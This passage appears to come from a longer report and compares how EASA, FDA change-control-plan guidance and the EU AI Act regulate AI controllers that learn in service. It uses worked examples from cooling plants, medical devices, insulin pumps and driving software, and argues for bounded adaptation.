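The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025. In answers printed in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, the agency states that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". It expects developers to train offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes. The statement begins with "at this stage", so the agency may relax its position later.

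This exclusion is not yet law. The November proposal is general, and a second one, planned for 2026, will apply it to particular fields of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). When EASA (2026) presented its approach to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it covered monitoring, configuration control and change management, but did not mention learning in service. The magazine's quotation is therefore better read as a statement of the agency's intentions than as the wording of a rule.

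In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", where a person may be absent during the operation. Extending the guidance to reinforcement learning is compatible with a ban on learning in service, because developers can train a controller in a simulator and then lock it.

The ban probably has little effect on aviation for now. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for AI that works jointly with people or acts on its own while a person can override it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI to have no operational authority.

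Under the proposal, organisations would still have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. But a locked controller can't adapt to any drift that monitoring detects. The operator has to restrict the controller or use a fallback until a new version passes the change process, so a ban on live learning makes the quality of the fallback more important.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

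A US manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative that lets the manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August of that year. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the guidance is not binding.

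In an earlier version of the guidance, FDA explained the plan's three parts in detail, and the agency's Gioia Guerrieri lists the same parts for the 2025 version (Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*):

- The description of modifications states what may change, how often, whether software or people make the change, and whether it reaches every device or only some.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
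- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of unstable patients it detects within a fixed margin of the original device's. Suppose the original detects 90 percent and the margin is 2 percentage points. If three successive updates each lose 0.8 points, every version is within the margin of the one before, but the third detects only 87.6 percent, below the 88 percent minimum. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version it would replace, which prevents this gradual decline.

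The result also has to be statistically within the margin. If we treat the original 90 percent as exact and a new version scores 89.2 percent, the manufacturer needs about 1,800 test cases to be 95 percent confident that the version's true score is above 88 percent. With 1,000 cases, the version would have to score about 89.6 percent. If a version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out.

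The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific, testable changes, and the device must keep its intended use. In one hypothetical case, the retrained alarm software turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim this ability. In another, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers this change, but the manufacturer still needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the protocol.

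The guidance is less definite about automatic updates. FDA uses "continuous learning" for any change that software makes without a human step, a broader category than live learning. It will consider plans for such changes, including for devices that adapt continuously during use. It suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency early. However, none of the guidance's six sets of examples includes a device that retrains itself. The guidance mentions rollback only in an appendix question about whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for it.

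Some of the missing detail was still under discussion in late 2025. Guerrieri listed the choice of boundaries among the open questions for mental health devices that use generative AI. FDA was also asking for public comments on how to measure how AI devices perform in real use and what should trigger a response. A manufacturer can apply to sell a device that learns in service, but can't look up how much evidence would be enough.

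The law firm Ropes & Gray, commenting on the December 2024 version, wrote that a plan takes substantial work at the start and that it was not yet clear whether updates would reach users sooner. It also warned that settling key points in separate discussions with each manufacturer could lead to inconsistent advice.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many industries and places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These systems need a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements, and another after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them at the first assessment, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a copy of the provision. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes, so a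 provider can't just declare that anything may change.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers to monitor performance after sale. Developers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The rules on data also call for bias checks, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", a passage that EASA quotes in a presentation of its own proposal. The office controller that recorded the cooling it delivered as the cooling the building needed had this kind of feedback loop.

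In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations, partly because technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the EU's product laws. As of December 2026, operators do not yet have to meet them.

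Many plant controllers may fall outside the high-risk class. AI can enter that class as a "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, excluding those that only optimise performance. A controller sold to save electricity in an office would probably not qualify, while the same program sold to keep a hospital's medicine store cold might. The classification thus depends on the provider's stated purpose, although the program could fail in the same way in both settings.

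Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery and its controllers. The European Commission must instead write the requirements, including those on logs and monitoring, into the machinery rules.

Approval in advance has a weakness when one system's output is another's input. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and reacts to smaller changes in those rated high-risk. The first program's provider releases an update, covered by a plan declared in advance, that makes its estimates more accurate.

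Suppose the ward program treats anyone with a risk above 10 percent as high-risk, and the update lowers an elderly patient's estimate from 12 to 9 percent. The new estimate may be better, but the ward program's testers used the old estimates. The patient now gets a less sensitive alarm, even though nobody has changed the ward program. CERRE concludes that the update would probably not count as a substantial modification, and asks who should be responsible for the combined effect. An office has the same problem if a new load forecast feeds an old cooling controller.

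CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition means more work before sale and fewer reassessments later. It is difficult to apply to a controller with many parameters, because testers can't examine every combination the provider would like to permit.

### One overnight update under three sets of rules

The three approaches differ in which kinds of learning they permit and which they restrict. Suppose the office controller's software retrains the policy every night, tests it and installs it before morning, with no person involved. This is a batch update, but by FDA's definition it would be continuous learning. EASA's statement allows offline learning with controlled changes, but leaves open whether a program alone can control them.

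The table compares this update with two others. It assumes that each set of rules applies to the controller and that the change is significant.

| Change | EASA's stated position | FDA guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain, test and install a version | Allowed through a controlled change process | No new submission if the authorised plan covers it | Probably no new assessment if the first one covered it |
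| Software does the same overnight without a person | Unclear | Possible under an authorised plan; boundaries advised | No new assessment if fixed in advance and assessed |
| Parameters change while the controller is in control | Not permitted | Possible in principle, case by case | No new assessment if fixed in advance and assessed |

The rules would be easier to apply if they also specified how much evidence each version needs before it takes control. With unattended nightly updates, each version in the office makes only 288 decisions, regardless of how the law classifies the updates.

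### How often operators update their systems

Some operators outside aviation update their systems much more often than every four weeks, the time needed to detect a doubled failure rate in the earlier example. All the results in this table come from the teams that developed the systems.

| System | What changes | How often | Main safeguard | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plants at two sites (Luo and colleagues) | Model that scores possible actions | Daily | Limits on actions; the building system can take over | 9 and 13 percent energy savings |
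| Data-centre cooling (*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*) | Plant model and policy | Plant model follows live data | Simulator tests of each new policy | Up to 4.09 percent energy savings |
| Coding model (Jackson and colleagues) | The model's parameters | Up to every five hours | Tests before each release | 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages |

The cooling trials provide the strongest evidence for energy savings because they regularly compared the AI controller with the conventional one. They provide much weaker evidence about the safety of any one version, because each version was in use for only a day. Safety therefore depended more on the building system's ability to change the AI's actions or take over than on any single version's record.

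The coding model can change faster because it has many users and they can reject a bad edit. An office controller on the same five-hour schedule would make only 60 decisions per version, enough to show that the failure rate is below about 5 percent but no more than that. The 3.13 percent figure measures users' reactions, not whether the code is correct.

Driving software is harder to update quickly, because serious failures are rare and can kill people. The usual process is the batch update that the National Academies describe. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, and it releases a new version every month. The fleet drives about 4.2 million miles on each version. One version would have to stay in service for five and a half years to reach the 275 million fatality-free miles required by the earlier calculation, which assumed no prior knowledge. The company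 therefore has to rely on simulation, less serious events and the records of earlier versions.

California's new reporting rules suit this situation better than the old counts of deactivations, because hard braking and immobilised vehicles are much more common than deaths. But the reports need to identify the software version. If a company pools data from a year of monthly releases, improvements in eleven can hide a fault in the twelfth.

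Automated insulin pumps come closest to live learning. They read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust the dose. Some recalculate the wearer's daily insulin need every few days and scale later doses to match. That need differs between people and can change within days because of illness or exercise, so a manufacturer can't keep up by retraining one version for everyone. FDA's guidance allows such local changes, provided the manufacturer explains in its plan which conditions justify them.

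A pump of this kind needs a limit on the total change as well as on each step. Suppose a wearer needs 40 units of insulin a day, and a faulty sensor reads too high for a month. If the pump may raise its estimate by 10 percent every three days, ten adjustments would take it to about 104 units, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar. If the estimate must also stay no more than 20 percent above a doctor's setting of 40 units, it stops at 48. That is still too much, but it leaves more time for the wearer or an alarm to detect the fault.

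### Whether a ban on live learning makes controllers safer

The main argument for a ban is that a locked controller's record describes the controller now in use. Without a ban, the operator would need to prove that self-modification is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Ordinary monitoring is a poor substitute, as the example of the rising gain showed. A ban also prevents a false sensor reading from changing the policy before anyone has checked it.

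Opponents reply that the plant changes anyway, and Shen and colleagues cite the driverless cars that hit emergency vehicles. Those crashes are a good reason to keep improving the software, but not necessarily to let it learn while driving, because a car would have to be in collisions before it could learn from them. Engineers could instead collect such cases, retrain offline and test the result.

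The delay in releasing updates is a better argument against banning live learning, and it matters more when the plant changes quickly. Suppose the office chiller loses 1 percent of its capacity a month. Engineers train on four weeks of records, test for one week and take four more weeks to release the new version. The average record is then about seven weeks old, so the new version overestimates the chiller's capacity by about 1.6 percent. By the time the next version replaces it four weeks later, the error is about 2.5 percent. A modest safety margin can cover that, so a ban on live learning does this operator little harm.

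After a sudden 20 percent loss of capacity, however, the batch process would leave the controller with the wrong capacity value for more than a month. The operator can manage this delay without live learning. A monitor can detect the loss, staff can correct the capacity value in the shield, and a fallback controller can run the building on hot afternoons until the new version is ready. If there is no adequate fallback, a ban on live learning does keep a stale controller in service.

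The case for adapting a controller in service is strongest when changes happen over days rather than months, recur often and differ from one unit to the next. Changes in a patient's insulin needs meet all three criteria. Most changes in an office building don't, although changes in a chiller's condition may.

For those cases, narrow adaptation within fixed bounds is a workable compromise. The office operator could lock the neural network and let the controller adjust one number, the chiller's current capacity as a share of its capacity when new. The number must stay between 75 and 100 percent. It may fall by up to 5 percentage points a day but rise by only 1, because underestimating the capacity wastes electricity, while overestimating it can leave the rooms too warm.

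After a sudden 20 percent loss of capacity, the estimate could be correct within four days. If the true capacity is 80 percent but a faulty sensor makes it look like 100 percent, and staff find the fault after three days, the estimate will have risen only to 83 percent. However, after a real repair from 80 to 100 percent, the controller takes 20 days to use the chiller's full capacity, unless an engineer confirms the repair and resets the estimate.

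Engineers can feasibly test this design by trying 11 values of the number, 2.5 points apart, in each situation. They also have to test it while the number is changing, because even this small amount of learning adds a second feedback loop. Each decision record should include the number so that staff can tell whether failures cluster at one end of the range. If the number reaches a bound and stays there, the operator should treat that as an alarm, because the plant has probably changed more than the engineers allowed for.

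Bounded adaptation can't teach a driving system to recognise a new kind of vehicle, and a repair can make its bounds outdated. It therefore works best alongside batch updates, with engineers reviewing the bounds at each release.

A strict ban on learning might not cover this design. An engineer could describe the capacity estimate as a parameter that the controller learns, or as memory that a locked policy reads along with the temperature and the load. The building would behave identically under either description. Regulators who want to prevent instability would therefore do better to limit how far and how fast stored numbers can change the controller's actions, and to require tests over that whole range.
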